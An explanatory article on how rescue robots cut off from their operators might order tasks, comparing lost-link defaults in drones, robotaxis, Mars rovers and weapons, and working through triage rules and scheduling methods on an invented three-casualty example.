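# How autonomous robots should choose between tasks when cut off from their operators

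## What choice does a robot face when it loses contact?

Rescue robots search for people, reach them or carry them out of places too dangerous for human rescuers. Most work under an operator, who directs or supervises them from a distance, usually by radio. The radio connection can fail for a few seconds or for the rest of the mission, and it tends to fail underground and inside damaged buildings, where robots are most useful. If a robot loses contact when it has more tasks than it can finish in time, it has to choose their order itself, and when the tasks involve helping injured people, that order may determine who survives.

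Armies and fire services already use robots for this work. According to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026), Ukraine's defence minister counted more than 9,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in March 2026. In April a Ukrainian unit sent a ground robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman near Lyman because Russian drones had made an ordinary ground evacuation impossible. But people still carry most of the wounded. Soldiers cited in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* said robots carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations.

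### Why links fail

*Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) lists what an operator needs from a radio link: two-way traffic, no gaps, little delay, protection against interference, and normally enough bandwidth (capacity to carry data) for live video. Link loss, the failure of communication between robot and operator, happens when the surroundings prevent the link from meeting some of these requirements, often through several causes acting together.

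After a fire at a chemical plant in Germany in November 2024, a damaged reactor turned out to hold a gas that a shock could set off. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from the Field* how their team sent in a tracked robot to open a valve while its operators stayed more than 200 metres away. Brick walls reinforced with steel severely weakened the signal. The team didn't have time to set up a Wi-Fi network across the safety zone, so it used the manufacturer's own low-bandwidth radio instead, with two repeaters on nearby roofs. That link held, and the robot opened the valve. The fire brigade also flew a drone to get a second view from inside, but broke off the flight because the radio signal did not penetrate the building.

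Tunnels disrupt radio links as badly as steel does. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015) reports short range, frequent disconnections and abrupt changes of quality in the tunnels of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A link can also be overloaded by its own traffic. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (Rouček, Pecka and colleagues, 2021) points out that operators steer mainly by video, which takes so much bandwidth that it limits the number of robots in a mission. A document of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists other transmitters as a further cause, along with the effects of terrain and atmosphere on radio waves. Jamming is deliberate interference, in which someone transmits on the robot's frequencies with enough power to drown out the operator's signal. The robot may be unable to tell jamming from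 the effect of a thick wall easily, although the two would justify different guesses about how long the silence will last.

Links can also fail by degrees. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of international aviation standards that becomes applicable on 26 November 2026, defines the stages for remotely piloted aircraft. An interruption is any temporary state in which the link is unavailable or discontinuous, adds too much delay, or delivers data of inadequate integrity. The "lost C2 link decision time" (C2 stands for command and control) is the longest an interruption may last before someone must declare the link lost, after which the aircraft is in the lost-link state. A slow or garbled link can therefore count as lost, and somebody has to decide in advance how long a robot should wait before starting its lost-link behaviour, the default its makers programmed for this case, such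 as stopping, returning or carrying on.

### What a cut-off robot still has

A robot that loses contact can no longer rely on its operator to observe and make judgements. It has only what it carries, which varies greatly between robots.

Rouček and colleagues built their robots for a contest in which radio was sure to fail. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had teams of robots search mines and an unfinished or disused site for objects such as backpacks and mobile phones, with only one person allowed to control each team. The wheeled robot carried a laser scanner with a range of up to 200 metres, five cameras covering the full circle around it and a sixth pointing upwards. Its onboard computers identified objects in the images, built the map and located the robot on it, all without needing a radio link. The battery lasted an hour and a half on the wheeled and tracked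 robots, an hour on the six-legged ones and 10 to 20 minutes on the drones, so a drone that waits ten minutes for the radio to return may have no power left for its mission.

The robot at the chemical plant was much less equipped to lose contact. Lichtenfeld and colleagues had a module with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and exploration software, but they removed it because it needed Wi-Fi and could not withstand the corrosive air. The robot then had only the manufacturer's cameras, and a person drove it by hand. Nothing in their account suggests that the robot could have finished the job if the radio had failed inside.

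Besides sensors, a map and a battery, a robot may carry advance instructions, which are priorities and limits that people set before the mission for the robot to apply when it cannot ask them. A planned route is a simple kind. According to a Ukrainian regiment cited by UA.News, soldiers scanned a route with a laser and made a three-dimensional model of it, and their robot then drove nearly 20 kilometres along it without an operator stepping in, using cameras and sensors to find its way and detect obstacles. A route does not specify what the robot should do if it finds two wounded people beside the road.

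The operator may also have time to add to these instructions before the robot loses contact. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* recommends that robots predict how far their energy and radio will reach, and warn the operator before either runs out. After such a warning, the operator can still set the order of tasks by radio, which isn't possible if the link drops without notice.

### Remote control, supervised autonomy, full autonomy

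Whether a robot faces a choice when it loses contact depends on how much it can do alone. Under remote control, a person steers every movement, as the operators at the chemical plant did when they took about ten minutes to drive the short distance to the valve. If the link fails, such a robot can only follow the default its makers set, so its makers have already made any choice between tasks.

Under supervised autonomy, the robot drives, avoids obstacles and maps by itself, while a person gives it goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Lichtenfeld and colleagues would have liked at least some of this autonomy. They knew where the reactor stood, so a robot that could drive itself to a point marked on a map would have freed its operators to watch the surroundings. Under full autonomy, the robot carries out the whole mission and chooses what to do next, with no person involved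 after the start.

A robot that loses contact still has a mission it was given. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, a glossary from the US standards institute, describes autonomy as a system's ability to reach goals assigned by an operator or another system. It measures the level of autonomy by independence from people, and rates the difficulty of the mission and of the surroundings separately. This separation is useful because a robot may need no help on a scanned road but a great deal of help choosing between two casualties.

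*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous robots over 16 search missions. Some operators who had to watch without intervening began to suspect that the robots did not need them, and one found that the robots chose their directions very logically. However, robots got into trouble both with and without human help, mostly with little risk of damage. In one autonomous run, a robot caught on a piece of equipment and the operator had to use the emergency stop immediately. An operator who had lost contact with the robot could not have sent that command.

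A supervised robot that loses its link therefore either stops being useful or becomes fully autonomous while the link is down, whether or not anyone has judged it fit to operate that way.

### Triage and START

Human rescuers who cannot help everyone at once have long used triage, which means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care and how likely care is to help. *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment* (Bhalla, Frey and colleagues, 2015) cites a dictionary definition in which the purpose of the priorities is to "maximize the number of survivors". *ARTEMIS* (Senthilkumaran, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023), which describes a four-legged robot that questions casualties, explains that triage usually has two stages, a rapid sorting on the spot and a second sorting when patients reach the treatment area. A robot choosing whom to carry out faces the rapid stage, which is also the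 subject of a contest, the DARPA Triage Challenge.

The best-known scheme for rapid sorting in the United States is START, short for simple triage and rapid treatment. It comes from Newport Beach in California, and Bhalla and colleagues call it the standard since the 1980s. The guide *Triage*, written for first responders, allows no more than a minute per casualty and only two kinds of treatment on the way, opening a blocked airway and stopping severe bleeding. A responder goes through these steps:

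1. Tell everyone who can walk to go to a safe place nearby. They get a green tag, "minor".
2. Begin with whoever lies nearest and check for breathing. If there is none, tilt the head back to open the airway. A casualty who still does not breathe gets a black tag, "deceased" or "expectant". One who starts to breathe gets a red tag, "immediate".
3. Count the breaths of those who were breathing already. More than 30 a minute means red.
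4. Check the circulation. No pulse at the wrist means red, and so does a delay of more than two seconds before colour returns to skin that the responder has pressed.
5. Give a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". A casualty who cannot follow it gets a red tag. One who can, having passed the other tests, gets a yellow tag, "delayed".

*START Flowchart Cards* (2022) shortens the last three tests to "30", "2" and "can do". The scheme is almost a computer program already, though a programmer would have to settle a few details that a person would overlook. For example, it has no rule for exactly 30 breaths a minute, so Bhalla and colleagues had to group that rate with the faster ones before they could apply START to patient records.

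In CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, from the US health department, red means that the casualty needs medical attention within minutes, or an hour at most. Yellow covers serious injuries that should not get much worse for several hours, and green covers people who are unlikely to get worse for days. Black is for casualties who are unlikely to survive because of their injuries, the level of available care, or both, and CHEMM adds that they should have pain relief. The steps above assign black only by whether the casualty breathes, without judging the chance of survival. Bhalla and colleagues note that a rival scheme, SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and transport), considers the chance of survival with the resources at hand, and that START does not.

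Under START, rescuers give each casualty a colour and move the red ones first. START doesn't rank the reds or account for how long each rescue takes. Rescuers who expect more help within minutes can manage without this, and the guide has them go round again and re-sort casualties as their condition changes. The gap is serious for a robot working alone with one stretcher, because it has to choose one red casualty to leave with.

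### Three questions in one

The choice raises three separate questions that people often conflate: what information the robot can have about the casualties, the ground and its own state; which order of action is best given that information; and who is entitled to decide that order.

While the link works, people answer all three questions so quickly that they are hard to tell apart. At the chemical plant, a member of the crisis team looked at the robot's pictures and confirmed which reactor and valve were the right ones, which is a question of knowledge. Planning the approach by weighing the risk of an explosion against the risk of leaving the gas where it was is a question of the best action. The plan was finalized in a meeting with the company's crisis managers, and the task force then chose to go in, which is a question of authority. The triage guide likewise has responders report what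 they find to an incident commander, who is in charge of the rescue.

Progress on one question does not carry over to the others. A better sensor may show that a casualty's breathing is failing, but not whether a small chance of saving that person is worth delaying help for two others. A planning program may compute the rescue order likely to save the most people, but it cannot determine whether the number of survivors is the right measure or whether anybody has agreed to let a machine act on it. Giving the robot permission to act does not improve what it can see. The robot of Senthilkumaran and colleagues is designed to address only the question of knowledge. It finds casualties, rates the urgency of each from 1 to 5 and sends the ratings to human responders, who decide what to do. Without a link, the ratings cannot reach the responders.

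### The three-casualty example

An invented case lets readers compare methods and theories on the same figures. Three people, A, B and C, lie injured in a collapsed building. A is the worst hurt and lies farthest in. One robot can reach them and bring them out one at a time, but it has just lost contact with its operator.

| Casualty | Time to bring out | Chance of survival if out by minute 20 | Chance of survival if out later | Chance of survival if left behind |
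|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 minutes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 10 minutes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The clock starts when the link fails. Each time covers a round trip, so the times of successive trips add up. A casualty who comes out exactly at minute 20 counts as out in time. The battery lasts for all three trips, no other help arrives, and the link stays down. At first the robot also has these figures and can rely on them, which is a generous assumption.

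All the numbers are made up, only to make the conflict clear. Bringing out all three casualties takes 40 minutes, and their chances fall after 20. Real evacuations are far less regular. In UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*, a robot carrying one man got stuck in the mud in an open field, a second robot had to pull it out, and the operation took more than six hours.

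## What do robots do today when the link fails?

Makers of drones, robotaxis, Mars rovers and weapons have all had to decide what their machines do when no operator can reach them. Their answers differ mainly because the machines can do different kinds of damage. A drone can fall on someone, a car can hit someone or block a street, a rover can ruin itself where no one can repair it, and a weapon can kill the wrong person. Hardly any of these makers were thinking about cases where an injured person is waiting for help.

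### Drones

A small drone that loses its link usually hovers, flies home or lands, according to CFI Notebook, a study site for pilots. Hovering gives the radio time to recover, but it drains the battery without getting anything done. Landing keeps the battery from running out in mid-air, but the drone comes down wherever it happens to be. The return-to-home function is built in, according to Pilot Institute, a training company whose advice to pilots begins with where to set the home point. Flying home tends to bring the drone back into radio range and saves the machine, but leaves its task undone.

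Larger unmanned aircraft share the sky with airliners, so other people have to be able to predict their movements. In the United States, crews program a lost-link procedure into the aircraft's flight management system along with the flight plan. When the link fails, the aircraft can transmit the code 7400, which appears on the air traffic controller's screen as "LLNK" or "LL". The controller then follows a section of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standing orders called *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*. The controller looks up the procedure in the aircraft's certificate or waiver and coordinates with colleagues so that the aircraft can carry it out.

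The link consists of an uplink for commands and a downlink for reports from the aircraft. UAS Vision's *FAA Ads UAS to Lost Link Procedures* notes that losing either one counts as lost link, so a pilot who can still send commands but receives no reports has lost the link. The 2016 FAA notice that introduced the code also called for flight termination, or deliberately ending the flight, if no link could be established. The FAA added the notice to its orders for controllers in April 2017.

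The scheme works only if the aircraft follows its prewritten plan exactly. If it computed a better plan after losing contact, controllers would clear the airspace for the wrong route. This reason for sticking to a fixed plan is much weaker for a rescue robot in a collapsed building, where there is no air traffic to clear, although a human team working nearby might still want to know where the robot will go.

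US rules also limit how far away most commercial drones can be when the link fails. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the current rules, Part 107, bar them from flying beyond the pilot's sight without an individual waiver. Pilot Institute lists a lost-link procedure among the most common requirements for getting one. CSIS objects that the restriction becomes a serious handicap in disasters, when the area that needs help may stretch for dozens of miles. The FAA has proposed further rules, Part 108, for routine flights out of sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under federal review.

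### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars generally stop and request human help when their software is uncertain, according to Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2025). At Waymo, which runs robotaxis in San Francisco, a team of "fleet response" agents answers these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The car still drives itself, so it depends on its link far less than a remote-controlled robot does.

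On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes ask a human agent to confirm before it crossed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

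The city's account is harsher. After a hearing on 2 March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases people had to retrieve the cars by hand, and in at least two of those first responders did it. At least three cars held up emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

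Both accounts can be true, since a car may cross several dark lights before it stalls at one. But the 7,000 crossings don't measure how much trouble the stalled cars caused, which depends on how long they blocked the road. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long that was, or to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

By Waymo's account, the cars' questions got through, but the agents could not answer them fast enough. This was not link loss in the strict sense, but the effect is the same for a car standing in a junction. ICAO's standard for remotely piloted aircraft counts excessive delay as an interruption of the link, though in San Francisco the delay came from the agents' backlog rather than the radio. Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software. Testing one car at a time would probably not have revealed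 the problem, because it starts when a whole fleet asks for help at once.

Some of the stalled cars blocked other stalled cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car independently. Waymo's staff therefore also had to decide what to do first, and the company told the hearing that it has since created a triage-type system for ranking operational issues.

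During the outage Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. In the longer term, it plans to have the cars request confirmation less often. It introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and it is now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. The two proposals are compatible. Fewer requests would shorten the queue, but the software would then act without a person's confirmation in more situations, and a regulator could check which ones.

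### Mars rovers

Mars rovers are routinely out of contact with their operators. Engineers have only limited opportunities to communicate with a rover, so they send instructions for one or more sols (Martian days) at a time. Traditionally, they gave every activity a fixed starting time and left generous margins between activities. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that in several science campaigns, the older rover Curiosity finished its blocks of activity more than 20% early on average. It then sat idle until the next starting time, using energy to stay awake.

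Perseverance, which landed in 2021, carries software that can reschedule its activities on board. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that built it, calls the whole system Simple Planner. It works roughly as follows:

1. People on Earth list the sol's activities with the expected duration and energy use of each, the times at which it may happen, and any other activity it depends on. They also rank the activities.
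2. The planner takes the highest-ranked activity and finds the times that satisfy its constraints.
3. It checks whether the rover can be awake and warm enough at one of those times without using too much energy.
4. If so, it places the activity in the schedule, and doesn't go back to move or delete it in order to make room for something else.
5. It does the same with the next activity in the ranking, and so on to the end of the list.

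When an activity fails, or finishes early or late, the planner can run again with the new facts. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 15 reschedules per sol and states that "this is not an optimal planner". The planner has to run on a slow computer that also runs many other jobs, and JPL was content to leave some time and energy unused.

In the three-casualty example, if someone had ranked A first, a planner of this kind would give A the first 20 minutes and fit B and C in afterwards, without testing whether A should go last. The quality of the plan therefore depends heavily on the people who set the ranks. Gaines and colleagues found ranks hard to set even for rover activities, because the activities can finish early, overrun or fail in so many combinations. They developed a tool that simulates running a plan many times with random variations,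 partly to help choose the ranks.

JPL gave the planner control in stages. It first ran Perseverance on 5 October 2023 (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). At first, activities could start early or late but had to keep their order. Later the team let the planner reorder activities within user-set limits and add optional ones if enough time and energy remained. By 29 January 2025 it had run 257 plans over 429 sols. Staff had filed 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system, but none forced the team to stop using it. These are JPL's own figures, but they are unusually complete.

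Moffi and colleagues report that the system helped early on, when two attempts to collect a rock sample failed. It switched the rover off after each failure instead of leaving it awake, which saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge and let the team try again on the next sol. Waldram also lists functions that JPL built but never switched on, because they were not useful enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing staff to use them. One would have let the planner choose between versions of an activity that used more or fewer resources. Scientists on the mission had worried about losing control, and JPL told them that they would still decide what the rover did and that the planner would adjust only the timing.

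If Curiosity's next plan does not arrive, the rover goes into what engineers call runout. *Sol 597 Update On Curiosity From USGS Scientist Ken Herkenhoff* explains that engineers append a "runout sequence" to every day's commands, which the rover carries out if it has received nothing newer. During runout, Curiosity waits and does some basic monitoring of its environment, as NASA's *Sols 1657-1658* describes. In July 2023, a transmitter fault on Earth kept a three-sol plan from reaching Curiosity, and it went into runout. NASA's *Sols 3885-3886* (2023) stressed that nothing was wrong with the rover.

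Safe mode is a response to a fault in the rover itself. Curiosity entered it on sol 1389, apparently because of a software problem. NASA's *Curiosity Update* reports that the rover did not carry out its three-sol plan, and that scientists suspended further planning while engineers studied the data. It is useful to distinguish such a fault from a lost link, because a robot that treated every loss of contact as a fault would stop far more often than it needed to.

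The longest silence comes about every two years, when the orbits of Mars and Earth prevent communication for about two weeks. Before this solar conjunction in 2021, the Perseverance team stowed the rover's arm, checked that it stood in a safe place and loaded three sequences of commands lasting six sols each, according to NASA. The commands covered only activities that posed no risk to the rover and needed no daily checks of the results. Simple Planner was not yet on the rover, but the team has since used it for almost everything except solar conjunction. JPL gives Perseverance the least freedom when it is cut off for longest, which makes sense if a mistake could destroy the rover and a few quiet weeks would mean losing only some science.

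A proposed lander for Europa, a moon of Jupiter, would have less time to spare. Gaines and colleagues describe a mission of about 30 days on a fixed supply of energy, with the lander out of contact for more than half of that time. They think its software would have to account for how valuable each sample is and how likely each action is to succeed. This is much closer to what a rescue robot needs than a fixed ranking is.

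### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, has a rule for lost communications. The rule, whose wording dates from 2012, covers semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets a person has chosen. Their designers must ensure that, if communications degrade or fail, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorized operator has not already selected.

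Under the clause, the weapon may still attack targets that a person chose before the link failed, but it may not add new ones while it is cut off. The remaining danger is that a chosen target may change in the meantime, for example because soldiers surrender, and the operator then can't call off the attack.

The same text allowed human-supervised systems to select targets themselves for the close defence of bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but not to select people as targets. The department reissued the directive in 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reproduces the new version's scope, which excludes unarmed platforms, whether remotely operated or autonomous. The directive, including its ban on new targets, therefore does not limit which casualty an unarmed stretcher robot may pick.

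Vehicles can already do a lot without an operator before anyone has to choose a target. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS* reports that DARPA tested four ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October 2026, as part of a program to develop vehicles that can work when communications and satellite navigation are disrupted. An operator set the missions, and the vehicles explored and mapped the ground without constant control. One stopped at a suspicious box with a drone inside and sent the information back to the operator, who decided to launch a simulated missile strike. The vehicles could have kept driving without a link, but the operator needed one to decide on the strike.

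### Robots that evacuate the wounded

People remotely steer most of the ground robots that carry wounded soldiers in Ukraine. Dnes.bg's *Роботи на бойното поле*, which relays March 2026 reporting by Business Insider, notes that these robots are harder to control remotely over varied terrain than drones are in the air. The robot described in the first section, which drove itself along a scanned route, is an exception.

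The US Army has been trying out similar machines. In spring 2026, soldiers in Lithuania practised evacuation with the UNEX, an amphibious electric vehicle of Ukrainian design that carries up to 1,700 kilograms. El Español's *EEUU cambia el rescate en combate* (2026) reports that when the vehicle won an Army competition that March, one quality the judges liked was that soldiers could control it remotely over long distances from a ground control station. Remote control depends on a link, although the article's headline calls the vehicle autonomous.

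From 4 to 13 November 2026, soldiers in Honolulu tested equipment from six companies for moving supplies and evacuating casualties. At least one vehicle, built on a Polaris four-wheeler, could navigate by itself. MeriTalk's report on the tests does not mention what any vehicle did when it lost contact. Officials discussed batteries, engine noise, and vehicles that tipped too easily or could not cope with the terrain. The companies have about 45 days to improve their systems before the next assessment, when the Army may test how they handle a lost link.

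None of these accounts describes what the machines do when their link is jammed, though jamming is the obvious threat to all of them. A vehicle that a person steers continuously will most likely stop, possibly with a wounded soldier on board, unless its makers gave it a stored route or a way to retrace its path.

There is also no sign that any of these robots chooses between casualties. They are flatbed carriers that cannot pick anyone up, so a casualty must climb on or be lifted on by someone else. People at the scene therefore decide who goes first, and the operator decides where to send the vehicle. A robot faces the choice alone only if it can reach casualties who have no helper beside them and load them itself, as the invented robot in the three-casualty example can.

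### When stopping is safe and when it is costly

| Robot | Default action | What it protects | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Hovers, flies home or lands | The drone and people below it | It wastes its battery hovering, or turns back from someone who needs it |
| Large unmanned aircraft | Flies a procedure that its crew programmed before the flight | Other aircraft | Conditions have changed since the crew programmed it |
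| Robotaxi | Stops and asks a person to confirm | Passengers and other road users | Replies are slow and the car is blocking the road |
| Mars rover without new commands | Waits and does basic monitoring | The rover | The rover loses days of research |
| Mars rover with an internal fault | Suspends its plan and enters safe mode | The rover | The rover loses days of research |
| Semi-autonomous weapon (2012 rule) | Engages no target that a person has not already selected | People whom no operator has selected as targets | A selected target surrenders and nobody can call off the attack |
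| Remote-controlled evacuation vehicle | Not documented, but probably stands still | The vehicle and people around it | A casualty is on board or waiting for it |

Stopping is a good default when the situation will be much the same once the link returns. A rock on Mars will still be there next week, so when Curiosity missed its commands for sol 596, the team could resend almost the same plan for the next sol. A car in a parking space can wait for hours without harming anybody.

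The same car stopped in a junction blocks space that other people need, even though it has hit no one and so has behaved well by the usual standard of road safety. The ambulance in San Francisco lost 40 minutes. A delay that long could use up most of the time left to treat a casualty with a red tag under START. Waymo's order to pull over and park was a better way to stop because it moved the cars to places where waiting did little harm.

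A rescue robot does harm by waiting, wherever it parks, because the casualties get worse in the meantime. In the three-casualty example, a wait of just one minute removes A's only chance and means that either B or C comes out too late for the better odds. Designers can easily overlook this harm because it doesn't look like an accident, as driving over someone would. If the robot stands still while someone dies two rooms away, its log shows that it followed its lost-link behaviour correctly.

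Waiting has some value for a rescue robot, since many interruptions last only seconds and the operator may have information the robot lacks. But how long it should wait depends on how fast the casualties are getting worse, and a time limit fixed in the radio settings does not adjust for that.

A possible compromise, modeled on the rule for weapons, is for the robot to finish whatever an operator has already chosen and take on nothing new. A robot with orders to fetch B could then fetch B while the link is down. After that trip, two people would still be inside, and the robot would have no instructions about either of them.

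## How can one robot work out whom to help first?

A cut-off robot that has carried out its last instruction needs a way to choose which casualty to help next. The simplest is to follow a fixed ranking. More elaborate methods compute the likely result of helping casualties in each possible order, and some also account for what the robot may learn on the way. These methods can save more people than a fixed ranking, but they depend on figures the robot may not have.

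### Priority rules

A priority rule ranks tasks without computing outcomes, so it requires little information. "Most severe first", for example, requires only a judgement of who is worst hurt. In the three-casualty example, it sends the robot first to A, who comes out at minute 20 with a 0.3 chance of survival. B and C follow at minutes 30 and 40, each with a 0.4 chance. The expected number of survivors is the sum of these chances, 1.1.

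The "nearest first" rule requires only distances. It sends the robot to B and C first, and both come out in time to have a 0.8 chance of survival each. A comes out at minute 40 with no chance of survival, so the expected number of survivors is 1.6.

Nearest first does better here only because the nearest casualties happen to have good chances that they would lose by waiting. If B and C kept their 0.8 however long they waited, most severe first would give 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.9, while nearest first would still give 1.6. The better order depends on how much each casualty loses by waiting, which neither rule takes into account.

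Researchers have made the same complaint about START. Mills (2012), in *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents*, objects that START ranks its classes in a fixed order without explicitly considering the available resources. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm* adds that "worst first" gives poor results when resources are scarce.

If the most urgent casualties are also the quickest to treat, they should go first no matter how many others are waiting. Argon, Ziya and Righter (2007) proved this in *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System*, using a model in which a crowd of patients needs a single resource, such as an operating room, and patients die if it doesn't become free for them in time. If the urgent patients take longer to treat, the best order generally depends on how many patients there are. With few patients it tends to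 be best to start with the urgent ones, but with many it is better to start with the quick ones. The three-casualty example is this harder case, because A is the most urgent but takes twice as long as B or C.

Argon and colleagues tested how far a fixed rule can fall short of the best possible policy by generating sets of 5,000 random scenarios. Each scenario had up to 100 patients of each of two types, and the more urgent type took longer to treat. In the set where patients died about as fast as staff could treat them, "time-critical first" reached 18% fewer patients than the best policy on average, and 57% fewer in the worst scenario. When patients declined very slowly, it reached only about 3% fewer on average. A crude rule therefore performs worst in emergencies where time is short, which is when rescuers are most likely to fall back on one.

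They also proposed a better rule that is still simple. The rescuer estimates, for each type of patient, how many of the others will die during the treatment, and starts with the type that has the smaller number. In the set where time-critical first lost 18%, this rule lost less than 0.1% on average, although it did worse in some sets where patients declined more slowly. A version of it works on the three-casualty example. If the robot fetches A first, B and C lose 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total. If it fetches B first, A loses 0.3 and C loses nothing, because C can still be out by minute 20. The robot should therefore start with B or C, whose figures are the same. Argon and colleagues warn that their model is too simple for rescuers to apply directly.

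Human rescuers need simple rules because they can't do much arithmetic in a minute per casualty, though a robot can. But people also get attached to the rules they know. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* describes a drill with 20 actors and 79 mannequins in which emergency medical staff scored casualties with 91.7% accuracy using the Sacco Triage Method and 71.0% using START. They still preferred START, wrongly believing it was faster and more accurate. A robot's human teammates might likewise distrust a computed triage order, even if it would save more people.

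### Scheduling to maximize expected survivors

The robot needs to know how long the trip for each casualty takes and how the casualty's chance of survival depends on when they are brought out. It adds up the chances of survival for each possible order of rescue and picks the order with the highest total. That total is the expected number of survivors, so this method assumes that the expected number of survivors is the right thing to maximize.

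The three-casualty example has six possible orders, but B and C are interchangeable, so there are only three different results. The chance of survival is in brackets.

| Order | A comes out at | B comes out at | C comes out at | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | minute 20 (0.3) | minute 30 (0.4) | minute 40 (0.4) | 1.1 |
| B, A, C | minute 30 (0) | minute 10 (0.8) | minute 40 (0.4) | 1.2 |
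| B, C, A | minute 40 (0) | minute 10 (0.8) | minute 20 (0.8) | 1.6 |

The best plan is to fetch B and C first, then go to A. Going to A last takes no time away from B and C, and it might help if the estimate of zero is wrong.

Trying every order soon becomes impossible. Ten casualties can be put in about 3.6 million orders and 15 in more than 1.3 trillion. Dynamic programming avoids most of this work by starting from the last trips and working backwards. In the example it goes like this:

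1. Suppose B is already out at minute 10. Going for C next adds 0.8 and leaves nothing for A. Going for A next adds nothing and leaves 0.4 for C. The best the robot can still get is therefore 0.8.
2. Suppose instead that A is already out at minute 20. B and C then add 0.4 each in either order, so the best the robot can still get is also 0.8.
3. Add the first trip. Starting with B gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and starting with A gives 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1.

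The program only has to track who is still inside, because it can work out the time already used from who is out. With 15 casualties, there are 32,768 possible combinations of people still inside, which a small computer can handle easily.

### How wrong can the estimates be?

A robot will rarely know survival chances to one decimal place, so it matters how large an error would change its choice. If *p* is A's chance of survival, starting with A gives *p* + 0.8 expected survivors, and starting with B and C gives 1.6. A should therefore go first only if *p* is greater than 0.8. The estimate was 0.3, so it could be too low by almost 0.5 without changing the decision.

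Fairly large errors in the estimates for B and C would not change the choice either. Starting with A would be better only if their chance when brought out early were below 0.55 rather than 0.8, or their chance when brought out late were above 0.65 rather than 0.4. Even if C turned out not to exist, fetching B first would still be better than fetching A first, at 0.8 compared with 0.7.

Errors about time are more dangerous. If the trips to B and C take 11 minutes each, C comes out at minute 22, and the plan gives only 1.2. That is still slightly better than 1.1, but A should now go first if A's chance is above 0.4, rather than 0.8. A small delay therefore makes the choice much more sensitive to A's prognosis. The sharp deadline at minute 20 exaggerates the effect, since real patients usually decline more gradually, but the example still suggests that the robot should improve its estimates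 of travel time as well as its medical estimates.

The same check works with any numbers. The robot moves each estimate to the ends of its plausible range, alone and together with others, and solves the problem again each time. If the first trip never changes, better information about those estimates isn't worth any delay.

### What if the battery won't last?

In the example the battery lasts for all three trips. If it didn't, the robot would also have to decide whom to leave out. The standard model for this is the orienteering problem. *Energy-Aware Collaborative Exploration for a UAV-UGV Team* (2026) defines it on a network of sites with a fixed start and end. Each site has a reward, and each route between sites uses up part of a total budget. The task is to find the path that collects the most reward without going over the budget. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves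 every large case exactly in a reasonable time, so planners normally use approximations. In that paper the rewards represent the information a drone is expected to gain from each viewpoint, and the budget keeps the drone within its flight time.

With a 20-minute battery, the robot in the example can bring out A alone for 0.3, or B and C for 1.6. With 30 minutes it still can't fetch all three, and B and C remain the best pair. It fetches A only if the battery lasts 40 minutes, and then last.

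In the standard orienteering problem, rewards don't depend on when the robot arrives, which is a serious gap for rescue work. With 40 minutes of battery and rewards of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, every order scores 1.9, including the one that starts with A. A planner for casualties has to use rewards that shrink over time, which combines orienteering with the scheduling problem above. The standard version is better suited to mapping rooms or searching for people whose condition the robot can't yet know.

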